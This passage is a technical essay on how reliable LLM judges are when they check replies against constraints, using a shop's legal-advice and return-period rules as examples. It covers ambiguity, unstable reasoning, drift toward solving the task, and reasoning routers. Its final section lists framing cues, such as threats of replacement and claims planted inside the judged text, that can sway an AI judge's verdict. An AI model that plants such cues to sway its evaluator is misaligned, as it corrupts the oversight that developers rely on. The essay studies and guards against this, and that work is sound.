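Labelled verdicts are useful only if the labellers interpret the constraint the same way. Two careful labellers can disagree about whether the kettle reply gives legal advice without either making a mistake. Such disagreements have at least four sources, and fixing one may not fix another.

### Four sources of disagreement

The most obvious source is a vague term. The shop's rule doesn't define legal advice, so the sentence on consumer law breaks the rule if the term covers any statement about a customer's rights, but not if it covers only recommendations. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates vagueness from ambiguity in a narrower sense, where an instruction lacks the context a reader needs to work out what the speaker meant. More detail doesn't always help. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out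 that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves the model to decide whether a borderline case fits, and that terms such as "objectivity" mean different things in different political traditions.

People can also agree on what legal advice is but disagree on how much of it breaks the rule, when the rule doesn't state a threshold. Suppose the reply ended with "Keep your receipt in case there is a dispute." Both colleagues might call this a very small piece of legal advice. One fails the reply because the rule allows none, and the other passes it because nobody would consult a lawyer about something so minor.

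A rule's wording can conflict with its purpose. The shop presumably forbids legal advice to keep customers from relying on its legal opinions. If the shop had to print a standard notice of statutory rights under every reply, the notice might violate the rule as worded but would hardly defeat its purpose. A reply that mentions another customer who sued the manufacturer and won contains no advice, read literally, but it clearly encourages the customer to sue.

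Finally, a reply can partly meet a constraint. "I can't give legal advice, but most people in your position write to the manufacturer first" refuses to give advice and then gives some. The colleagues may agree about each part and still disagree on the label, because they have to choose one label for the whole reply.

A longer analysis by the judge can show what each reading implies for the reply, but in most of these cases only the shop can decide which reading it wants.

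### Naming a failure and passing the reply

An AI safety researcher who reviewed thirty verdicts by hand found a case where the judge followed its instructions literally. The judge had to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the response discussed a different one. The judge described this as a failure, yet passed the response because it found no claims about the right subject. Thirty verdicts are too few to show how common such cases are.

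In the fact-checking errors that Xu studied, judges could often detect a conflict that their verdicts didn't reflect. Here the verdict follows from the guidelines, so a second call that compares the verdict with the reasoning would have nothing to correct.

The verdict may not even have been wrong. A reply to the kettle customer that is only about toasters gives no legal advice, so a judge checking only that constraint should pass it. But if no other constraint requires the reply to deal with her kettle, it passes the whole evaluation, and the shop's reported failure rate is too low.

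For a given rule, a judge that always follows the literal wording errs in a consistent direction, so averaging over repeated runs can't remove the errors. It misses failures when the wording is narrower than the rule's purpose, as with the story about the lawsuit, and reports failures that don't matter to the shop when the wording is broader, as with the printed notice.

### Stable verdicts and unstable reasons

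*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) gives reason to doubt that developers can find ambiguous constraints by running the judge many times and looking for verdicts that change. The study used two invented applications for personnel departments. One writes performance reviews and the other writes "career vision statements", which describe an employee's professional goals.

Shergadwala divided each application's instructions into objective ones, which have a true or false answer, and subjective ones, which concern tone or style. Shergadwala excluded rules that apply only under some condition, because a judge that sees no sign of the required action can't always tell whether the condition was false or the model failed to follow the rule. A model turned the remaining instructions into yes-or-no questions, and human experts checked them. The result was eight objective and seven subjective questions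 per application.

Four models each wrote one output for each of 80 made-up employees, 320 outputs in total. The same four models then judged the outputs, all using the same prompt, which asked for a brief justification and then a yes or no on each question. The models ranged from a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Each judge assessed every output 90 times at temperature 0.

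A program extracted the core of each justification, such as a word count, a quotation or an assertion, and grouped the extracts by similarity. *Reasoning stability* is the share of runs in the largest group. If 45 of 90 runs give the same word count and the rest give various others, reasoning stability is 50%.

| Application | Instructions | Verdict agreement | Lowest reasoning stability | Highest reasoning stability |
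|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review | objective | 99.88% | 19% (word limit) | 99% (required opening phrase) |
| Performance review | subjective | 99.98% | 40% (encourages improvement) | 76% (avoids jargon) |
| Career statement | objective | 99.30% | 30% (word limit) | 97% (headline opens with a verb) |
| Career statement | subjective | 99.99% | 35% (action-oriented) | 83% (punchy slogan) |

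The verdicts hardly ever changed, even on the subjective questions, but the reasons often did. For the 200-word limit in the performance reviews, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. The text passes both times, although at least one count is wrong. On a text of 198 words, the same miscounting could easily change the verdict.

Suppose the judge passes the kettle reply in every run. In one run, it treats the sentence on consumer law as general information. In another, it counts the sentence as advice but excuses it because the shop had already offered a refund. In a third, it overlooks the sentence. Because the judge doesn't interpret the rule the same way each time, the matching verdicts are weak evidence that it has read the rule correctly. If the next reply cites the law without offering a refund, the runs could disagree.

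However, low reasoning stability doesn't always mean that a judge's reading has changed. A judge may cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another to show that a statement is action-oriented, and both may be good evidence. The grouping also had to be strict enough to separate a word count of 155 from one of 156, so it probably splits some prose justifications that differ only in wording. The word counts are therefore more convincing evidence of faulty reasoning than the low stability figures for tone.

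The high verdict agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because temperature 0 removes most of the randomness. The judges that Lee and colleagues ran at temperature 1.0 gave inconsistent verdicts on 3% to 15% of constraints. The labels were also very unbalanced on some questions, such as whether the headline opens with a verb, where agreement was 99.8% but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact of the imbalance. That is fair as a point about consistency, but high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a judge that answered yes to everything would also have perfect agreement.

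The study has no gold labels, so it can't show how many of the stable verdicts were wrong. It also measures agreement only between runs of the same judge, so it wouldn't detect a disagreement between two judges that read "legal advice" in opposite ways but are each perfectly stable.

### Why clear cases say little about borderline ones

Gold labels make it possible to check correctness, but only on cases where the labels are beyond dispute. *SEQUOR* includes a test of four candidate judges on its deliberately satisfying and violating answers, for 500 pairs of a constraint and a task. Averaged over the answers by Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2, the results were:

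| Judge | Right on satisfying answers | Right on violating answers | Right overall | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% | 93.2% | 0.10% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% | 93.6% | 0.35% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.05% |

The last column counts replies from which the researchers couldn't extract a verdict. It doesn't show how often a judge was undecided, since the test had no category for answers that could be judged either way.

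All four judges caught nearly every violation but also failed 9% to 15% of the answers meant to satisfy the constraint. If all those answers did satisfy it, a model that met every constraint would score only about 88% under GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers chose for their main experiments because it is more efficient than GLM-4.7. But violating a constraint on purpose is easier than satisfying it, so some of the answers meant to satisfy the constraint may have violated it.

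These results provide little evidence about the legal-advice rule because the researchers had already removed constraints that judges read differently. They had three judges assess responses to each constraint on 100 tasks and kept the constraint only if all three agreed on at least 70% of the tasks. They give "Write a creative response" as an example of a constraint this filter should remove. Three of the four candidates in the table were also the judges in this filter, so they were tested on constraints chosen partly because they had agreed on them. The benchmark also leaves out constraints on what a response should discuss, and a ban on legal advice is probably one of these.

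Deliberate violations tend to be clear cases, even when the rule is vague. Ordinary replies are more likely to be borderline, because when a model instructed to follow the rule breaks it, the violation is usually accidental and slight.

### Extra labels and abstention

A "partly met" label suits the reply that refuses to give legal advice and then gives some. It doesn't suit the original kettle reply, because that reply breaks the rule completely under one reading and fully meets it under the other.

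In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend adding a "Maybe" label to "Yes" and "No" for such cases, and telling raters to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable. They call a rating task *fully specified* if every combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable has its own option. A team that also wants to record partial compliance would need four labels: met, partly met, not met, and open to either reading.

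A judge won't necessarily use an added label well. "Partly met" was already the hardest label for the judges that Lee and colleagues tested, and to use "open to either reading" a judge must recognise its own doubt, which models often fail to do. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions they shouldn't answer, such as those with no answer. Models were usually right when they abstained, but reasoning models often failed to abstain when they should have, and larger Llama models were no better at it than smaller ones. If judges behave similarly, "open to either reading" would be a useful warning, but its absence wouldn't show that the rule was clear.

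Instead of asking the judge to abstain, a developer can use a cascade, which forwards the cases the judge is least sure of. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests one that starts with the decision model Jev. On prose without a reference text, however, every language-model judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident. Constraints on tone or legal advice may have the same problem, since they also give the judge nothing to compare the output with.

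Abstention has a drawback even when the judge has good reason to be uncertain. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the Tribunal abstained on many claims that a single judge got right. The shop would have to pay someone to read every reply on which the judge abstained.

### Splitting the constraint

The shop could also replace "give no legal advice" with narrower questions. Does the reply state what the law entitles the customer to? Does it recommend a legal step? Does it predict how a dispute would end? For the kettle reply, the answers are yes, no and arguably no. Each is easier to defend than a verdict on the original rule.

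Narrow questions probably also make the judge more accurate. *RubricEval* (2026) scores judges on individual rubric items in instruction following. Judges did better when they assessed one item at a time instead of a whole checklist, and explicit reasoning also helped. Using both made different judges agree more often. This is a reason not to check a whole list in one call by default. Widely used judges such as GPT-4o, now an old model, still struggled on the harder items.

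Agreement between judges can rise without the judges getting any closer to what people mean. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into sub-criteria and measured where five judges from three providers disagreed most. A separate model then rewrote only the most contested sub-criteria, without seeing any human labels. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, this raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance. It was also 0.074 higher than after the same number of edits to randomly chosen clauses, so the gain depended on targeting the contested ones. But the judges' agreement with human annotators didn't improve.

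This result makes sense if the rewriting model picks one reading of the constraint. It might define legal advice as "recommending a specific legal step". All five judges would pass the kettle reply, even though the company lawyer would still fail it. So the lawyer has to write or at least approve the new wording.

The shop also needs a rule for combining the answers. The kettle reply fails if stating a customer's rights is enough to break the constraint, but passes if breaking it takes two or more yes answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines this problem for judges that compare two outputs. A rubric may list several criteria without stating how much each one counts, so that output A wins under one permitted weighting and output B under another. Judges often pick a winner anyway, and in 577 cases they made a pick that the rubric didn't support and made it again when the outputs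 were swapped. All of these picks went to the output that met more of the criteria, although judges weren't allowed to decide by counting criteria. Judges of single replies may well count in a similar way when the shop gives them sub-questions but no rule for combining the answers.

### Worked precedents

The lawyer could rule on specific replies and give the judge those rulings as examples, instead of defining legal advice in general terms. The most informative examples are replies that comply with the constraint under one reading and violate it under another. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) generates such cases by giving a language model two versions of a policy and having it write short fictional scenarios that comply with one version and violate the other.

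For the shop, one version of the constraint could ban any statement about a customer's legal position, and the other could ban only recommendations of legal steps. The model would then write replies that mention the law without recommending anything, similar to the kettle reply. The lawyer's rulings on ten of these replies would show which version is closer to what the shop wants, or that the shop wants neither.

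Examples helped the largest judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested on safety, though slightly less than a written rubric did. But that test used pairs with an accepted winner, so it doesn't show whether examples can teach a judge one side of a disputed boundary. A judge might also infer the wrong rule from the examples, such as failing every reply that contains the words "consumer law".

### Scoring against a spread of human answers

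These remedies change what the judge reads or returns. If reasonable people still disagree, the developer also has to change how the judge is scored, because a majority vote hides the disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of collecting human answers: *forced choice*, where each person gives a single label, and *response sets*, where each person gives every label they find reasonable.

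Suppose ten lawyers assess the kettle reply. When they have to choose, six say "met" and four say "not met". Three of the six would also accept "not met" as reasonable, while the other seven accept only the label they chose. The share of lawyers who accept "not met" is then

p + (1 − p) × β = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

where p is the share who chose "not met" and β is the share of the others who would also accept it. If β were zero, only 40% would accept "not met", although the forced choices would look exactly the same. A shop that holds back any reply which at least half of its lawyers could reasonably fail would hold this one back, but it couldn't learn that from the forced choices alone.

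Now compare two invented judges. One always answers "met" and accepts nothing else. The other usually answers "not met" when it has to choose. When it may give several labels, it accepts "met" in 50% of runs and "not met" in 80%. The last column adds up the squared differences between these shares and the lawyers' shares:

| | Accepts "met" | Accepts "not met" | Matches the majority label | Squared distance from lawyers |
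|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.6 | 0.7 | | |
| Judge that always says "met" | 1.0 | 0.0 | yes | 0.65 |
| Judge that sees both readings | 0.5 | 0.8 | usually not | 0.02 |

The majority label favours the judge that ignores the lawyers' doubts. The squared distance favours the one that shares them.

To see how much the choice of measure matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues ran eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or consistent with the facts. They sampled each judge ten times per item in both formats. The judges differed widely in how they resolved doubt, with estimates of β on fluency ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

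In that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure comparing a judge's forced choices with people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error by 28 percentage points. In a separate experiment with five judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by allowing for more than one reasonable answer. Across the eleven tasks, selecting judges by squared distance between response sets worked better than selecting them by any of the forced-choice measures.

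The main weakness of this evidence is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers tried a range of values for β, based on what they had seen in the judges. The experiments show what can go wrong if people resolve doubt differently from judges, but they don't measure how people resolve it.

The method takes fairly little effort to adopt. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answers were enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as complete data. A shop could ask its lawyers to give both kinds of answers for 100 replies.

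### What a second call changes

Supporters of two calls can argue that a separate ruling call is more likely to detect ambiguity. A judge that writes out its reasoning tends to favor whichever reading that reasoning happens to support, and in a single call it then rules with the reasoning in its context. A ruling call that receives both readings of the rule can detect that they lead to different verdicts and abstain.

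The opposing argument is that the notes passed to the ruling call may leave out a second reading of the constraint. For example, a note that the reply "explains the customer's rights but recommends no legal step" makes it seem settled that legal advice means recommending a legal step. Including the original reply with the notes helps only if the ruling call identifies the other reading on its own.

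Researchers have measured parts of both arguments, but only on other tasks. Xu's separate question did reveal ignored conflicts, but that call included no earlier analysis, and the conflict was in the evidence, not in the meaning of a rule. Singh's judges did worse with notes alone, but it isn't clear whether the notes had left out a reading. None of these experiments tested a ruling call on a constraint with two defensible meanings, so we have no measurement of how often such a call would abstain correctly or accept one reading as settled.

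If the prompt asks the reasoning call for the best argument on each side, the call will produce both arguments even when the answer is obvious, and the ruling call may then abstain too often. It seems better to have the reasoning call state what each reading of the rule implies. For the kettle reply, the notes would give "not met" if legal advice includes statements about rights and "met" if it includes only recommendations. For a reply that tells the customer to sue, both readings give "not met", so the ruling call has no reason to abstain.

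A single call can fill in the same form, and a few lines of code can send the reply to a person whenever the two verdicts differ. Two calls are worth using for ambiguous constraints only if they work better than this cheaper arrangement.

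## When the judge starts solving the task

A judge can also go wrong on a constraint that has only one sensible reading, because it stops checking the constraint and starts doing the task. Suppose the shop's model gives the kettle customer a new reply:

> I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. You can return it within 14 days with the prepaid label from the parcel, and we will refund the full price.

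Suppose a shop replies to a customer whose kettle arrived broken, and the constraint is "Mention the 14-day return period". The reply clearly meets it, but two judges fail the reply because they assess something other than whether it mentions the period. One drafts its own answer to the customer, which offers a replacement kettle, and fails the shop's reply for offering only a refund. The other concludes that the customer should have more than 14 days to return broken goods, and fails the reply for stating the wrong period.

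This is *drift toward solving*, in which the judge works out its own answer to the task and grades the output against that answer instead of the constraint. If A(c) is the set of outputs that meet constraint c, the judge should decide whether output y belongs to A(c). A judge that drifts writes its own answer ŷ and decides whether y is close enough to ŷ. This can make it fail valid outputs and pass invalid ones. The reply above belongs to A(c) but fails because it differs from ŷ. The shop's original reply, which gives no return period, could pass if ŷ doesn't give one either.

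To show drift, one has to show that the judge's own answer changed the verdict. A draft in the reasoning isn't enough, because the judge may write one, set it aside and then look for the 14 days, which wastes tokens but doesn't affect the verdict. A wrong verdict isn't enough either, since the judge may have overlooked the passage.

### Constraints that call for some solving

A judge has to solve part of the task to check some constraints. Suppose the shop also requires each reply to state the correct refund. The kettle cost €40 and the customer used a 15% discount code, so the judge has to work out that the shop owes her €34 before it can check the reply. The same problem comes up when a constraint requires a program to work or a claim to be true.

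This justifies having the judge calculate the refund, but nothing else, such as comparing the rest of the reply with its own draft or assessing whether the shop should have offered a replacement.

Sometimes a judge can even check correctness without solving the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this "verification asymmetry" and give factorisation as an example. It is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but trivial to check a proposed answer. Likewise, a judge can check a staff rota for clashes without drawing up a better one.

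A developer can therefore list what the judge has to derive from the task for each constraint. The judge has to derive one number for the refund and nothing for the return period or the ban on legal advice, although it still has to interpret the ban.

### How far judging depends on solving

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) had the judge work out its own answer to math and reasoning questions before grading the replies. In one version, a separate call produced that answer, which then went into the judge's prompt as a reference. Later studies have clarified when this approach can work.

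Zhou, Xu and colleagues had fifteen models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, then had the same models judge the answers. Every problem had a known solution, which the judges didn't see. The judges reasoned in writing and then ruled each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts that solved it, with 64 attempts per model.

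Judges accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The researchers noticed that judges tended to write their own solution and compare the answer with it, so they had a model check the reasoning behind rejections of correct answers for mistakes the judge made while solving the problem. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained such a mistake.

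A simple model shows why a faulty reference mostly hurts correct answers. Assume that each problem has one right answer and that the judge accepts an output only if it matches the judge's own. Let s be the probability that the judge solves the problem, and m the probability that a wrong judge has made the same mistake as a wrong output. Then

share of correct answers accepted = s

share of wrong answers rejected = 1 − (1 − s)m

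| s | m | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

When a judge that compares answers with its own gets worse at solving the task, it wrongly rejects many more correct answers. It still rejects most wrong ones, unless it makes the same mistakes. Real judges also examine the steps of an answer, so a model based only on comparing answers exaggerates the effect. But the model probably understates the effect for customer replies, because there are many good ways to reply about a cracked kettle, and the judge's draft will almost never match the reply it has to check.

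The 39.1% is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring drift. But the judges had to decide whether answers were correct, so solving the task was a reasonable way to do it. The figure shows how often a bad solution accompanied a wrong rejection, not whether the bad solution caused the rejection or how often judges solve when the constraint doesn't call for it.

Overall, the models that solved more problems were also the better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty:

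| Problems | Share of attempts that solved them | Judging accuracy as the judge's own solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levels off at about 0.65 in mathematics and stays flat elsewhere |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once the judge solves about 90% itself |

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 0.5. According to Zhou and colleagues, Tan and colleagues had already found a link between solving problems and choosing between two answers to them. Krumdick and colleagues had found that a judge's performance depends considerably on whether it can answer the question itself.

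Part of this link may just reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at most tasks. The link also gives little reason to choose a judge for the return-period constraint by its mathematics scores. It should matter more for the refund constraint, where a judge that miscalculates will mark correct replies as failing.

Solving the task also gives a judge less protection against accepting wrong answers when a strong model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

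### Where longer reasoning helps a judge

If solving the task helps with some judgements and not others, the same should be true of longer reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Is Not Free* with three sizes of Qwen3, each with its built-in reasoning off and then on. The judges chose the better of two answers in JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They had to explain their choice in both modes, and the prompts were almost identical except that the non-reasoning prompt asked for a short explanation. The study therefore compares long reasoning with a short explanation, not with a bare verdict.

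| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens with reasoning, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

On all three benchmarks, reasoning produced the largest gains for the money in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judge worse. This fits Subramanian's results, where reasoning helped GPT-5.6 far more with correctness than with instruction following.

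The researchers also read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge widened the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. They give an example of each.

In the mathematics case, the two answers disagreed on a count of factors of 7. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning, the judge solved the problem itself, which this comparison required. It rounded 50/7 and 50/49 down to 7 and 1, added them to get 8, and chose the answer with that result.

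In the easy case, one answer attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge picked the iron oxide answer in both modes, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

The harmful case was a multiple-choice question involving a test of vibration sense with a tuning fork. The judge without reasoning chose the better answer, but for doubtful reasons. It treated three options as correct and favored this answer for settling on one of them, option D. The reasoning judge solved the question itself, concluding that it was about vibration sense and that the correct option was I, a 128 Hz fork. It then marked the better answer down for choosing D and for not fully explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz.

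This case closely resembles that of the kettle judge that objected to the 14 days. The reasoning judge reached its own answer, used it as the standard and also required an explanation. The judge had to decide which answer was correct, so working on the question was not a mistake. Only the demand for more explanation clearly went beyond the question. The study doesn't count how often judges widened the scope like this, so the argument relies heavily on one striking example.

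It is also hard to tell how much of the pattern applies to constraint checking. RewardBench 2 includes 160 pairs that test whether an output follows detailed instructions with many constraints, but the researchers' summary doesn't report those results separately. Unlike a constraint-checking prompt, theirs also told the judge to consider helpfulness, depth and level of detail, which gave it good reason to look beyond any one requirement.

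### Turning reasoning on only where it helps

Zhang and colleagues used these results to train a router, called RACER, that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. A small neural network reads numerical representations of the question and the two answers. Training looks for the policy π that gives

the highest average r, with average cost at most C

where r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, cost is the number of tokens relative to the non-reasoning mode, and C is the budget.

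New questions may differ from the training data, so the router is built to cope with a less favourable mix of cases. During training, pair i gets a weight proportional to

exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ)

where r̄ is the average of r and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. At τ = 1, the value in the main tests, a pair with a wrong verdict counts e, or about 2.7, times as much as a pair with a right one. A similar weight can emphasise expensive pairs. When the test questions needed more tokens than the training questions, this second weight kept the router within its budget but lowered its accuracy.

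The researchers repeated the experiment with two related models, Llama-3.1-8B as the judge without reasoning and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama as the judge with it:

| Policy | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Reason on randomly chosen pairs | 75.0% | 2.88 |
| Router with a budget of 2.5 | 80.4% | 2.45 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

The router matched constant reasoning at about 60% of the cost. If its half-point lead is real, reasoning turned some right verdicts into wrong ones, and the router avoided some of these cases. But the two judges are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

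These Qwen3 models can't make this choice themselves. When the researchers asked each model whether it needed to reason about a pair, it answered yes more than 99% of the time. Asking a constraint judge whether it needs to solve the task may therefore not help prevent drift. A developer could instead turn long reasoning on for the refund constraint and off for the return period, without training a router.

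### Likely causes of drift

One likely cause is that the judge's context includes the task. The customer is asking for help, and a model trained to answer such requests may begin to answer this one. This explanation is untested because none of these experiments compared judges given the task with judges that weren't.

Training may also push judges toward solving. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers usually train open models to reason on problems with checkable answers, but don't explicitly train them to judge. The behavior of the judges that wrote their own solutions is consistent with this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one to solve problems and the other to check constraints, and compare how often each starts solving when asked to judge.

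The routing study partly tested the role of long reasoning by turning it on and off in the same model. Reasoning made some verdicts worse, and the tuning-fork case shows how this can happen. But long reasoning can also give a judge room to correct itself when it strays from the constraint. Zhou and colleagues found that extended reasoning helped with judging correctness, so length is unlikely to be the only cause of the worse verdicts.

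### Ways to keep the judge on the constraint

The cheapest remedy is to tell the judge not to solve the task. For the return period, the prompt could add:

> Check only whether the reply states a 14-day return period. Do not write your own reply, and do not consider whether 14 days is the right period.

It is unclear how well this works. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to score written solutions to mathematics and science problems for completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification. An instruction not to solve the problems would make sense there, because the judge could easily start solving them instead of scoring. But the study compares ways of producing the solutions, so it doesn't measure the effect of any instruction to the judge. Telling the judge not to solve the task would also be a mistake for the refund constraint, where it needs the €34.

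Hiding the task from the judge removes the request it might try to answer. A judge given only the reply and the constraint "Mention the 14-day return period" can still check that constraint. But the reply still mentions the customer's cracked kettle, and the judge could still start improving the reply. Also, a constraint such as "Answer every question the customer asked" can't be checked without the customer's message. Neither CreaEval nor Singh's evidence lock tested hiding the task, since both hid the output from the ruling call instead.

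Requiring the judge to quote the output lets code catch contradictory verdicts and can also expose drift. Once the judge has quoted the 14 days, code can overrule a verdict of "not met". If the judge fails a reply for legal advice when its actual reason is that the reply doesn't offer a replacement, it will find no sentence to quote. Quotations help less when a constraint requires something that code can't recognise, such as an apology that sounds sincere. The judge can quote the apology and still fail it for differing from the one it would have written. Singh found that asking for exact evidence in a single call barely changed agreement with human preferences, but didn't measure drift.

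Producing a reference answer in a separate call, as in the 2023 procedure, makes sense when correctness is the constraint. The first call doesn't see the output, so the output can't influence its answer. A person can also check the reference once and use it for every output on the same task, and short verdicts can be accurate when the judge has a correct answer to match. But a wrong reference will make the judge fail correct outputs, as the wrong solutions probably did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. For other constraints, a full reference reply could make drift worse, because it gives the judge a draft to compare with the output. The shop should pass on only the value the constraint needs, such as "correct refund: €34". None of the studies here measured whether either form of reference changes drift.

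A developer might also want to cut the reasoning short. The experiments in *CALM* are a reason for caution, although they concern solving rather than judging. In a preliminary test on competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 46.0% correct when it was stopped after giving the same provisional answer at four steps in a row, compared with 56.4% when it continued, so some of the later reasoning was useful.

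Liu and colleagues let the model continue but prevented it from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" after that point, since these words often begin a new line of thought. In the main experiments, with four models, this cut token use by 19% to 25% without lowering average accuracy. A developer who controls how the judge generates text could do the same once its provisional verdict has settled. That might stop a judge that has found 14 days in the reply from going on to assess whether 14 days is enough, but nobody appears to have tried using it to prevent drift.

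### Whether a ruling call catches drift or inherits it

Suppose the reasoning call starts solving the task and writes, "The reply gives a return period of 14 days. That is too short for a kettle that arrived broken." A ruling call that is given the constraint can use the first sentence and ignore the second. If the notes contain only "The reply gives the wrong return period", a ruling call without the reply will almost certainly repeat the mistake. A ruling call with the reply can check the return period itself, if it doesn't simply rely on the notes.

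Some of the judges studied by Elasky and colleagues checked a solution against the proposer's own rule instead of the task. A ruling call could make the same mistake by accepting a replacement question from the notes. It could also drift on its own if it sees the customer's message. Splitting the work between two otherwise identical calls shouldn't by itself reduce drift.

The most promising arrangement is probably to give the ruling call the constraint, the output and the quoted passages, but not the task. If a constraint depends on a value from the task, the reasoning call can supply that value as a separate item. A single call without the task might work equally well for most constraints, and it costs less.

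### An experiment that would measure drift

None of the studies above measured drift in two-call constraint checking, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Counting wrong verdicts wouldn't isolate drift from other causes. For example, the judges in *SEQUOR* rejected some answers that were supposed to satisfy the constraints. Drift could account for some of those rejections, but so could careless reading or faulty answers.

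A better test would first ask each judge, in a separate call, to do the task itself. The researchers would then write two outputs that both meet the constraint. One agrees with the judge's own answer and the other conflicts with it. For the return period, both replies would mention 14 days, but one would offer the replacement that the judge prefers and the other only a refund. The measure of drift would be

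D = P(fail | meets c, conflicts with ŷ) − P(fail | meets c, agrees with ŷ)

If a judge fails 12% of the conflicting replies and 4% of the agreeing ones, D, the difference between the two rates, is eight percentage points. The two replies in each pair should have the same length and tone, so that the difference comes from the content. A second set of pairs, in which both replies break the constraint, would show whether judges pass a violation more often when they agree with the rest of the reply.

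Each pair would go to a single-call judge with reasoning off and on, and then to the same judge with each countermeasure. The two-call versions should include one in which both calls see the task and one in which only the reasoning call does. The test also needs constraints that the judge must do some solving to check, such as whether the refund is correct, because a countermeasure that stops all solving could reduce D for the return period while making the judge useless for checking refunds.

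For the two-call versions, people would also have to label which analyses drifted. The break-even condition for repairs and damages then applies, with drifted analyses in place of wrong verdicts. If 5% of analyses drift and the ruling call corrects 60% of those, it reduces drift overall only if it drifts after fewer than about 3.2% of the sound analyses. At a 5% drift rate, 1,000 analyses would include only 50 that drifted, too few to estimate the correction rate precisely. Researchers could add analyses with planted drift, but it may be easier to spot than the drift that judges produce on their own.

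## How the surrounding context shifts verdicts

Even when a judge considers only the constraint, unrelated words in the prompt can change its verdict. Suppose the prompt for checking the original kettle reply adds that the shop's most experienced agent wrote it. This doesn't change the reply, so it shouldn't change the verdict on legal advice.

### A test for neutrality

Let z be the surrounding words in the judge's context and z₀ a plain version of them. A judge is neutral toward z if, for every verdict v,

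P(v | c, t, y, z) = P(v | c, t, y, z₀)

where c is the constraint, t the task and y the output. To test this, a developer holds c, t and y fixed, changes only the surrounding words and counts how many verdicts change. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, an early catalogue of judge biases, treat any difference between the two verdicts as a sign of bias. That is too strict for judges that sample their replies, because their verdicts can change even when the prompt doesn't. The developer therefore also needs to know how many verdicts change when the same prompt runs twice.

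Framing can come from at least five sources:

| Source | Example for the kettle reply |
|---|---|
| Consequences of the verdict | "If this reply fails, the shop will replace the model." |
| Earlier scores | "A previous check gave this reply 2 out of 5." |
| Opinions of other models | "Six other judges passed this reply." |
| Authorship | "The shop's most experienced agent wrote this reply." |
| Claims inside the judged text | The reply ends with "This is not legal advice." |

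The last source needs a different test because the claim is part of the output. The developer has to write two versions of the reply with the same substance, one with the claim and one without it.

A judge can reasonably let some kinds of context affect its verdict. If a careful lawyer has already failed a reply for giving legal advice, that is evidence the judge can use, whereas what happens to the model after the verdict is not. The test shows whether the added context changed the verdict, but the developer has to decide whether it should have.

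### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

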